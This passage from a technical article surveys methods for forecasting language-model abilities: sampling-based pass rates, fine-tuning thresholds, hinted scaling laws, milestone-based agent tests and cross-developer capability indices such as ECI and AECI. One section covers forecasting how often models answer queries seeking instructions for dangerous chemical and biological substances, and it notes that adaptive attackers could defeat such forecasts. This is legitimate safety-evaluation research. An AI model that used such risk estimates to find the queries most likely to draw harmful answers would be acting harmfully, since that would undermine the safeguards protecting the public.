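So far, studies of induction heads and grokking mostly explain improvements after they have happened, because researchers had to find the finished circuit before they could trace its formation. Developers could in principle forecast when a model will learn a skill from how often the training data calls for it. Suppose that one token in 10 billion calls for a skill and that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would then be just large enough, provided the model had the capacity. If the model needed only 100 examples, 1 trillion tokens would be enough. A developer might estimate the required number of examples from skills that its models have already learned, but would still have to recognise every passage that uses the new one. Michaud and colleagues' method for finding skills took so much computation that they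 applied it only to a model with 19 million parameters.

The combination account is the easiest to use today, because an evaluator can test the parts of a task on current models. If each of five necessary skills has improved from 70% to 80% and seems likely to reach 90% in the next model, a forecast of about 59% for the whole task is reasonable, with a wide range because the evaluator doesn't know how the failures overlap. The evaluator has to identify the right parts first, and the exceptions in Liu and colleagues' experiments show that an obvious way of dividing a task may not match how a model does it.

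All of these experiments concern pretraining or small networks trained from scratch. During reinforcement learning, a model can practise a skill that is rare in its pretraining text, so the skill's frequency in that text would then be a poor guide to when the ability will appear.

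## Predicting an ability that small models do not yet show

When every available model scores zero on a test, or no better than guessing, forecasters cannot determine a scaling law from the scores, because many different curves fit them. They can still get a trend by making the measurement finer or the task easier. They can sample enough answers to find rare successes, fine-tune the small models on the task, or show them part of the solution.

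### Sampling until an answer passes

If a model succeeds with a small probability p on each attempt, n attempts produce about np successes, and the standard error as a share of the estimate is

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

If a model's success rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 100,000 attempts to get about ten successes, and the estimate of the rate is then uncertain by about a third (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). An evaluator who made only 10,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

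*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PassUntil, which makes few attempts at easy questions and more at hard ones. It samples answers to a question until r of them pass, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. The paper sets r to 1 or 2 and stops after 100,000 attempts. The estimate for a single question is very rough, but averaging over many questions reduces the error.

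To forecast a larger model's success rate, PU, they use a law of the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4's coding pass rate, with model size N in place of compute:

PU = e^(−c × N^(−α))

Under this law, ln(−ln PU) is a straight line against ln N. Unlike OpenAI's method, PassUntil can include problems that small models almost never solve. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of models with 2.4 billion:

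| Task | Actual | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

They emphasise the result in the first row, but their question-by-question forecast on Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short, since the target models used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit.

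Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried longer extrapolations with the Pythia models and 128 problems from GSM8K. Their forecasts of the largest model's pass@1 and pass@100 became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute. The remaining error was about 10% of −ln(pass rate), so for a true rate of 5% the forecast might be from 3.7% to 6.7%. For pass@10,000, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth of the largest model's compute. Sampling many attempts reveals small models' successes, but in this experiment it did not allow a longer extrapolation.

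PassUntil forecasts also fail if progress speeds up. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks built around unusual patterns. On five of them, ln(−ln PU) bent away from the straight line, with larger models improving faster than the law predicts. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration, because they proved that if each step follows the law, the hardest step eventually limits performance and growth slows. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for a task and that a faster-improving one takes over. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not look for the circuits.

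The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes. For other tests, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to use fewer samples. The evaluator fits a distribution to the success rates of individual questions and uses it to calculate pass@k for a large k. The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution among questions the model has never solved.

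### Fine-tuning the small models

As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments showed, practice on a task lets weaker models score above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that the effect grows with the number of practice examples, and turned this into a forecast. They describe a score that stays flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E:

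score = B + A × max(0, E(D) − L)

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + E₀

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, B is the flat score before the threshold, and A sets how steeply scores rise after it. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

Suppose models start to beat chance at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, 2.05 after 1,600 and 2.00 after 400. Each fourfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.05. If α is 1, the same trend gives a threshold of about 1.85 for a prompt with six examples. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could therefore forecast this threshold before any model reached it.

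Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true thresholds. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast could be made:

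| Task | Compute of the first model past the threshold, relative to the largest fitted model |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These leads are short, and the standard for success was generous. The researchers counted any error up to 0.1 as a success, though many errors were much smaller. In another experiment, they estimated that LLaMA 2 would begin solving problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, at a loss 0.15 lower than that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a nearly threefold error in model size. They could not check the APPS forecast because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model.

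The forecast assumes that as the fine-tuning data shrinks to almost nothing, the threshold keeps moving in the same way. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and may not transfer to models with a different design or training method.

### Showing part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model alone and make the test easier. They use three kinds of hint:

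- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence the choice of each token.

The hint level H is 0 for the original test. For truncation and masking it is the share of the solution revealed, and for logit mixing it is the weight on the teacher's preferences. The researchers had the final answers removed from the worked solutions so that models could not simply copy them. They then fitted one law to every small model at every hint level:

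accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(uS + vH + w))

S is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute or parameters, σ is the same S-shaped function that converts loss into accuracy, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test. If v is four times u, seeing half the solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, so a small model's score with that hint helps predict a much larger model's score without it.

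The clearest test used Delphi, a family of models pretrained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Every model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing and models of at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points, although it was trained with at least a thousand times more compute. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low.

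They also tested masking and truncation on Qwen and Gemma models, using AIME and *Humanity's Last Exam*. Across all the families, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. The ordinary curve is a weak baseline because it has almost nothing to fit. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Forecasts with hints also beat two stronger alternatives, a law fitted to pass@k and a two-step forecast through the loss on worked solutions.

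A hint is useful for forecasting only if it raises better models' scores more. If an evaluator gave models the correct answers to a random half of the questions, every model that had scored zero would score 50%, whatever its underlying ability.

The forecast also depends on hints and scale trading off at a constant rate, which was nearly true for logit mixing on Delphi. In long extrapolations on Delphi, masking gave forecasts that were too low and truncation gave forecasts that were too high, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two. A developer could not know in advance that the errors would cancel on a new task. Random variation between training runs also affected accuracy. The average error for logit mixing was 10.2 points with one run at most compute budgets, compared with 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs.

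All three methods, as tested, need correct solutions, so they cannot be used on problems that nobody has solved. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they do not show how often hints would predict an ability that then does not appear.

### Starting an agent partway through a task

Sampling a huge number of attempts from an agent is rarely affordable. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated computer networks costs $3,000 to $5,000 if a frontier model uses its full allowance of 100 million tokens. At $3,000 each, 100,000 attempts would cost $300 million.

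An evaluator can instead divide a task into milestones and start the agent at each one. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, its chance of completing the task is 1 in 10,000. Estimating that chance to within a third takes about 1,400 short runs in total instead of 100,000 complete attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) revisits a 2024 test in which Phuong and colleagues used this method with two Gemini 1.0 models. On a four-milestone task, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task below 1 in 2,700. That bound holds only if the prepared starting points resemble the situations an agent would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues found that such estimates can be too low, which is more dangerous for a safety team than estimates that are too high.

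Starting partway through also helps with base models, which often fail at coding tasks because they cannot operate the tools. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, replayed successful runs by frontier models and found the step in each run at which the software first passed its tests. They gave each of ten base models up to 16 tries at that step, starting just before it. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.988 with the ranking of the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, whereas HumanEval's correlation was −0.394. This could help a developer choose which base model to post-train, but it ranks existing models and does not predict the score of a larger one.

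### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A safety team may also need to predict how an existing model will behave across far more queries than anyone could test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can look safe in a single trial.

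Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they use extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially. The highest score expected among n queries is then s × ln n + t, where s and t are constants. In terms of probabilities, this is

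−ln(highest p among n queries) = c × n^(−s), with c = e^(−t)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test. If the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, the law gives:

| Number of queries | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

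They tested the method on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and two of their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

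Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation. Sampling full answers is more realistic but takes much more computation when harmful ones are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer is counted as 1/10,000 of an occurrence.

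Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would break this assumption, and so might ordinary users who find new uses for a model. The constants are also specific to one model, so the developer has to estimate them again for its successor.

### Abilities nobody thought to test

All of these methods need a named task or behaviour and a way to recognise success, so developers cannot use them to predict an ability that their tests do not cover.

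Models can lengthen the list by proposing tests themselves. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), GPT-4o invented families of tasks, attempted them and marked most of the results. A filter kept only proposals that differed in an interesting way from earlier ones. After 5,000 proposals the system had 1,330 families, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, and people judged 92% of the tasks they reviewed to be clear and valid.

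About a fifth of the proposals were still new when the search ended, so it had not exhausted even one model's abilities. The search also covers only existing models. A developer could take the tasks that a current model fails and use sampling, fine-tuning or hints to forecast when a later model will succeed, but a future model may have abilities that the current one would never propose. Automated marking also agreed less with human judgement on tasks that people rated very difficult, where a forecaster would most want to find early signs of a new ability.

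## Placing models from different developers on one scale

Training compute is a good measure of a model's strength only within one model family. Developers' training methods differ in how much ability they produce from the same compute, and companies often keep their compute secret. They also report results on different benchmarks. To compare models from different developers, a forecaster has to estimate each model's strength from whatever benchmark results are available.

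### Finding the common pattern in benchmark scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then applies principal component analysis to them. The first component is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible.

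With scores measured from the average, the first component was

S₁ = 0.55 × GSM8K + 0.45 × MMLU + 0.38 × HellaSwag + 0.35 × HumanEval + 0.34 × ARC-Challenge + …

The other three benchmarks had smaller positive weights. Since every weight is positive, a model that does better on every benchmark has a higher S₁, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. S₁ accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. The second component contrasted mathematics and programming with common-sense tests, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three components accounted for about 97% of the variation.

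Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S₁ = θ × log₁₀ C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, and forecasters can use them to convert one family's compute into another's. With C in units of 10²¹ operations, the line for Llama 2 was 0.52 × log₁₀ C − 0.92, and the line for Qwen1.5 was 0.43 × log₁₀ C − 0.52. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ operations would have an S₁ of 0.34, and a Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ operations to match it. A forecaster can calculate this "Llama 2 equivalent" from benchmark scores alone, even for a model whose compute is secret.

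### Predicting stronger models and agents

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted S-shaped curves relating the first three components to task scores, using only models trained with relatively little compute, and then predicted the scores of models trained with more. For the two language tasks, they fitted 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations and tested 30 others. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the limit to a quarter of that, because many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. The square roots of their mean squared errors give the typical size of a miss:

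| Task | Typical error using compute | Typical error using components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions were accurate.

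For agents, they held out the top tenth of models on each of two benchmarks. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where they included GPT-4. The small error on AgentBench could be partly luck, because so few models were held out. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, so programming skill was the best guide to how well these early agents would perform.

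All these predictions used the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so they show that a forecaster can predict a model's results on an expensive test from its results on cheaper ones. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster would first have to predict the components, for example by extending the model family's trend line to more compute, and any error in that step would carry over into the final prediction. Ruan and colleagues studied only basic prompting and simple agent scaffolds, so their formulas don't account for the gains from long reasoning.

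### When models have taken different tests

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and Ruan and colleagues had less than 1% missing. Most collections have far larger gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

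expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the usual S-shaped function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose models X and Y take tests A and B, and model Z takes only B:

| | Test A | Test B | Estimated capability |
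|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model Z | Not taken | 88% | 3 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. We therefore have to fix one benchmark, as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande, and here we give test A a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Reversing the formula turns a score s into

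α × (C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s))

If test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, X's score of 73% gives it a capability of ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, and Y's 88% gives it a capability of ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. Y scored 50% on test B, so B has a difficulty of 2. X scored 12% on B, and ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ −2, so α × (1 − 2) = −2 and B's slope α is 2. Z scored 88% on B, so 2 × (C − 2) = 2 and Z's capability C is 3. The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on test A.

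Z's estimated capability depends on the other two models' scores. If Y had scored 92% on test A instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be 2.4, test B would look harder and less steep, and Z's estimate would rise to 3.9 even though Z's own score hadn't changed. Real indices reduce this problem by using many overlapping scores. Ho and colleagues included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and chose 253 constants to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

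The estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, on which nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated index based on this formula, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as its *Methodology* explains. It then estimates a range of plausible values for every other model and publishes the average and a 90% interval. Each interval describes the model's position relative to those two, which have no uncertainty by definition. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

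An ECI value becomes meaningful when we convert it back into expected scores. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A forecaster who expects a model to have an ECI of 155, give or take 3 points, would predict scores of 63% to 73% on WeirdML and 80% to 93% on ARC-AGI. A benchmark's difficulty matters just as much as its slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ECI. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of about 142 in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The model scored 78% on a mock version of AIME and 19% on FrontierMath.

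Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can change when Epoch adds results for other models. Forecasters should therefore take all their scores from the same version of the index.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic began publishing its own index, the AECI, in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method and added its internal test results. The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic counts configurations of the same model, such as with and without written-out reasoning, as separate models.

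AECI uses the same formula as ECI, but the benchmarks that determine each model's position are mostly different. Few models and tests link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so a small error in those links could shift all the internally tested models relative to other developers' models. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI values directly with ECI values. A forecaster who used ECI values for older models and AECI values for newer ones could mistake the change of scale for a change in the rate of progress.

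Outsiders cannot easily work out a conversion, because the internal benchmarks are secret. Anthropic published the AECI values only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* extracts them from it.

The AECI also becomes less precise for the most capable models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so few could measure its capability precisely. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

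### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

Indices describe individual models, but a developer deciding how much compute to buy may want to know what score a good team could reach with it. Zhang and colleagues estimated this score with their S-shaped curves, mostly from models with published weights. They grouped models by the pretraining compute of the base model, regardless of post-training, and fitted each curve to the 98th percentile of scores rather than the maximum, because outliers are common. Only about 2% of models with a given amount of compute should score above the curve.

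An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data. To find the edge, they penalised the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. The table gives the results at 10²⁴ operations, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's compute:

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Change in the edge over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some, at first |
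| BBH (hard BIG-Bench tasks) | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 54% | Upwards |
| MuSR (reasoning about long texts) | 53% | Little |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42% | Little |

To see whether the edge moved, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, between 0% and 4% of the newer models scored above the old edge, close to the intended 2%. In mathematics the share was too high, which suggests that the edge had moved.

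The later periods were only three months long, and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. A longer check used another 2,400 models released up to March 2026. The old edge still lay above nearly all the best scores. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the edge had risen mostly at the high-compute end.

Small models improved far more than one might expect from the stable edges (the highest scores attainable with a given amount of training compute). Zhang and colleagues estimated that, between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A likely reason for the MMLU-Pro gain is that developers trained later small models on more tokens. Those models would have used more compute, so they could score higher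 even if the edge stayed the same.

Post-training matters less for MMLU-Pro, where base models were already near the edge, than for mathematics and instruction following, where they were well below it. A developer could therefore use the MMLU-Pro edge to roughly forecast the score a model will reach with a given amount of compute, but would need good post-training to reach the mathematics edge. The edge reflects the training recipes of the models in the data, so a new method could raise it.

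### How much one number leaves out

The ECI and AECI both assume that a single number can describe a model's ability. This works well on average. In Ho and colleagues' data, the predicted scores explained 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. But the remaining errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

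Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component was close to their capability scale. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Claude models.

More pretraining compute does not reliably change these profiles. When Zhang and colleagues calculated components for their own collection, the first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. A forecaster can therefore use compute to predict general capability but needs other evidence, such as the developer's past models, to predict whether a new model will be unusually good at coding.

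The share of variance that one component explains also depends on how different the models are. Suppose general capability accounts for 80% of the variance in a collection and everything else for 20%. If we keep only models whose general capabilities are four times closer together, the variance from general capability falls from 80 to 5, a factor of sixteen. If the other variance stays at 20, general capability then explains only 5/(5 + 20) = 20% of the total. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' study were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A single capability score separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 well, but it may be a poor way to choose between two frontier models for a particular job.

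Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show that a model is unusually strong in one subject. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, the general index would predict a score of 50% and the mathematics index 74%. The indices cannot show which subject is improving fastest, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

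These scales measure how hard tasks are for AI models, as Epoch AI points out, and people may find the same tasks easy. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that tasks that are hard for models but easy for people make it difficult to place people and models on a single scale, and estimates four abilities instead. A model's index score, even if it is above the level of a human expert on some tests, is therefore weak evidence that the model can do tasks people find simple.

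### How the choice of benchmarks changes the index

When models have uneven profiles, their ranking can depend on which tests the index includes. If the tests are equally steep and no scores are near 0% or 100%, a model's index is roughly the average of the capabilities that the separate tests would give it. Two invented models show the effect:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Index from three coding tests and one mathematics test | Index from one coding test and three mathematics tests |
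|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Model Q | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.35 | 2.65 |

Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would nearly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

Their overall trend was less sensitive than this might suggest. They estimated a yearly gain at the frontier of 0.55 units, and the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of trials in which they dropped benchmarks at random. But this test cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, and theirs probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic considers benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable set could make Claude Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it already tracked, which avoids picking them to suit the result but may favour the skills it has chosen to work on.

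Developers can also train for the tests in an index. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which major developers had published results with ten for which they had not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published results, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far those models trail proprietary ones.

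For a safety team, the most serious problem is that the index may hardly measure the ability it is worried about. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build its cybersecurity index. A team worried about one ability should check how well the general index has predicted scores on relevant tests for the developer's earlier models. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating scores on those tests directly may work better when the index has predicted them badly.

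## Comparing architecture, size, data and methods across generations

A new generation of models usually differs from the last in its architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), size, training data and post-training. A capability index measures the overall gain between generations. Forecasting further gains also requires knowing how much each change contributed, because some sources of improvement can continue for longer than others.

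Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability in 2026 could have come from more compute or better methods. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, considers whether Anthropic had simply used far more compute than its trend implied. If so, later models might improve more slowly once compute returned to trend, whereas the faster pace could continue if better methods were responsible. The analysis could not determine the cause because there were no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

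A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose an index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In one year compute grew fivefold and the index rose by 10 points. The forecast for the next year then depends on how much of the gain we credit to better methods, assuming that methods keep improving at the same rate:

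| Efficiency gain from better methods | Share of the 10 points due to methods | Next year's gain if compute stays flat | Next year's gain if compute grows 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 3.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 3 times | 41% | 4.1 points | 15.9 points |
| 6 times | 53% | 5.3 points | 14.7 points |

All three rows fit the past year equally well. Their forecasts differ only when compute stops growing at its previous rate, which is when developers and governments most need them.

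Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide an improvement among its causes, because the causes interact. Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark. Better pretraining alone would raise the score to 50%, more reinforcement learning alone would raise it to 55%, and both together would raise it to 75%. Better pretraining then adds 10 points if we add it first and 20 if we add it second. Such interactions are likely in practice, since Shen and colleagues' chess models improved faster during reinforcement learning when they had seen more games in pretraining.

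### Comparing architectures at equal loss

To compare two architectures, researchers train models of several sizes with each one on the same text, then work out how much compute each needs to reach a given loss. The ratio is the better design's compute multiplier. Suppose both designs have the same irreducible loss, and the reducible loss of both falls as C^(−γ). If the new design's reducible loss is a fraction f of the old one's at equal compute, then

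multiplier = f^(−1/γ)

With the corrected Chinchilla value of γ, 0.178, cutting reducible loss by 5% is equivalent to using about 1.33 times the compute, and cutting it by 10% is equivalent to using 1.8 times the compute. Small differences in loss can therefore be worth a lot of money.

Lourie and colleagues tested this approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. The original 2017 transformer normalised after adding each block's output to its input, which is called post-norm. In 2018 Baevski and Auli normalised before each block instead, which is called pre-norm. An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings, but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. Researchers mostly settled on pre-norm in 2020, after a theoretical analysis showed that it made the start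 of training more stable.

Lourie and colleagues tried to answer the question using only small models. For post-norm, they trained 511 models with 4 million parameters, 512 with 34 million and 128 with 134 million, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters. For pre-norm, they trained 128 at each size. The whole experiment used about as much compute as four or five runs with a billion parameters, by their rule for converting between sizes. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest.

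Before comparing the scaling laws, the researchers checked how hard each design was to tune. When a random search has come close to the best settings, the losses of the best runs should follow a known statistical pattern. The pattern appeared readily for pre-norm, but only among the very best runs for post-norm. Pre-norm models also became much less sensitive to their settings as they grew. Post-norm models improved only slightly, and many of their runs still clustered around a poor loss.

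Pre-norm reached lower losses than post-norm for the same compute over the range of sizes tested. Beyond that range, the predicted ranking depended on how Lourie and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when they fitted a separate value for each design, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they fitted one shared value.

A small error in the fitted irreducible loss can reverse the predicted ranking of two designs. In an invented example, design A has 5% less reducible loss than design B, but the fit gives B an irreducible loss that is 0.02 lower. When B's reducible loss is 1.0, A leads by 0.03. The designs tie when B's reducible loss has fallen to 0.4, which takes about 170 times the compute, and beyond that point the fit predicts that B is better. An error of 0.02 in the irreducible loss would be enough to cause this reversal.

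Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the data, where the laws are most reliable. Their choice matches current practice, and post-norm lost even though it had four times as many tries at the two smaller sizes. But they knew the accepted answer in advance, so the match is weaker evidence for the method than a correct prediction about an unsettled design would be.

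### Total and active parameters

The models discussed so far, such as Chinchilla, use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The parameters the model uses for a given token are called its active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about 117 billion parameters in total, of which about 5.1 billion are active.

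For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the rule C ≈ 6ND is the number of active parameters. Training gpt-oss-120b on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5.1 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations. Using the total count would give an answer 23 times too high. But the active count understates how much the model can store, because different tokens use different experts. Neither count can therefore simply be used in a scaling law fitted to ordinary models, and a developer has to fit a new law that includes both counts or keeps their ratio fixed.

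Companies rarely publish either count for their closed models, so outsiders infer them from prices and from what the hardware can run. These inferences can be badly wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that they had about 650 billion active parameters. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶, Nesov revised the guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each one instead of 120. The compute rule gives

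6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations

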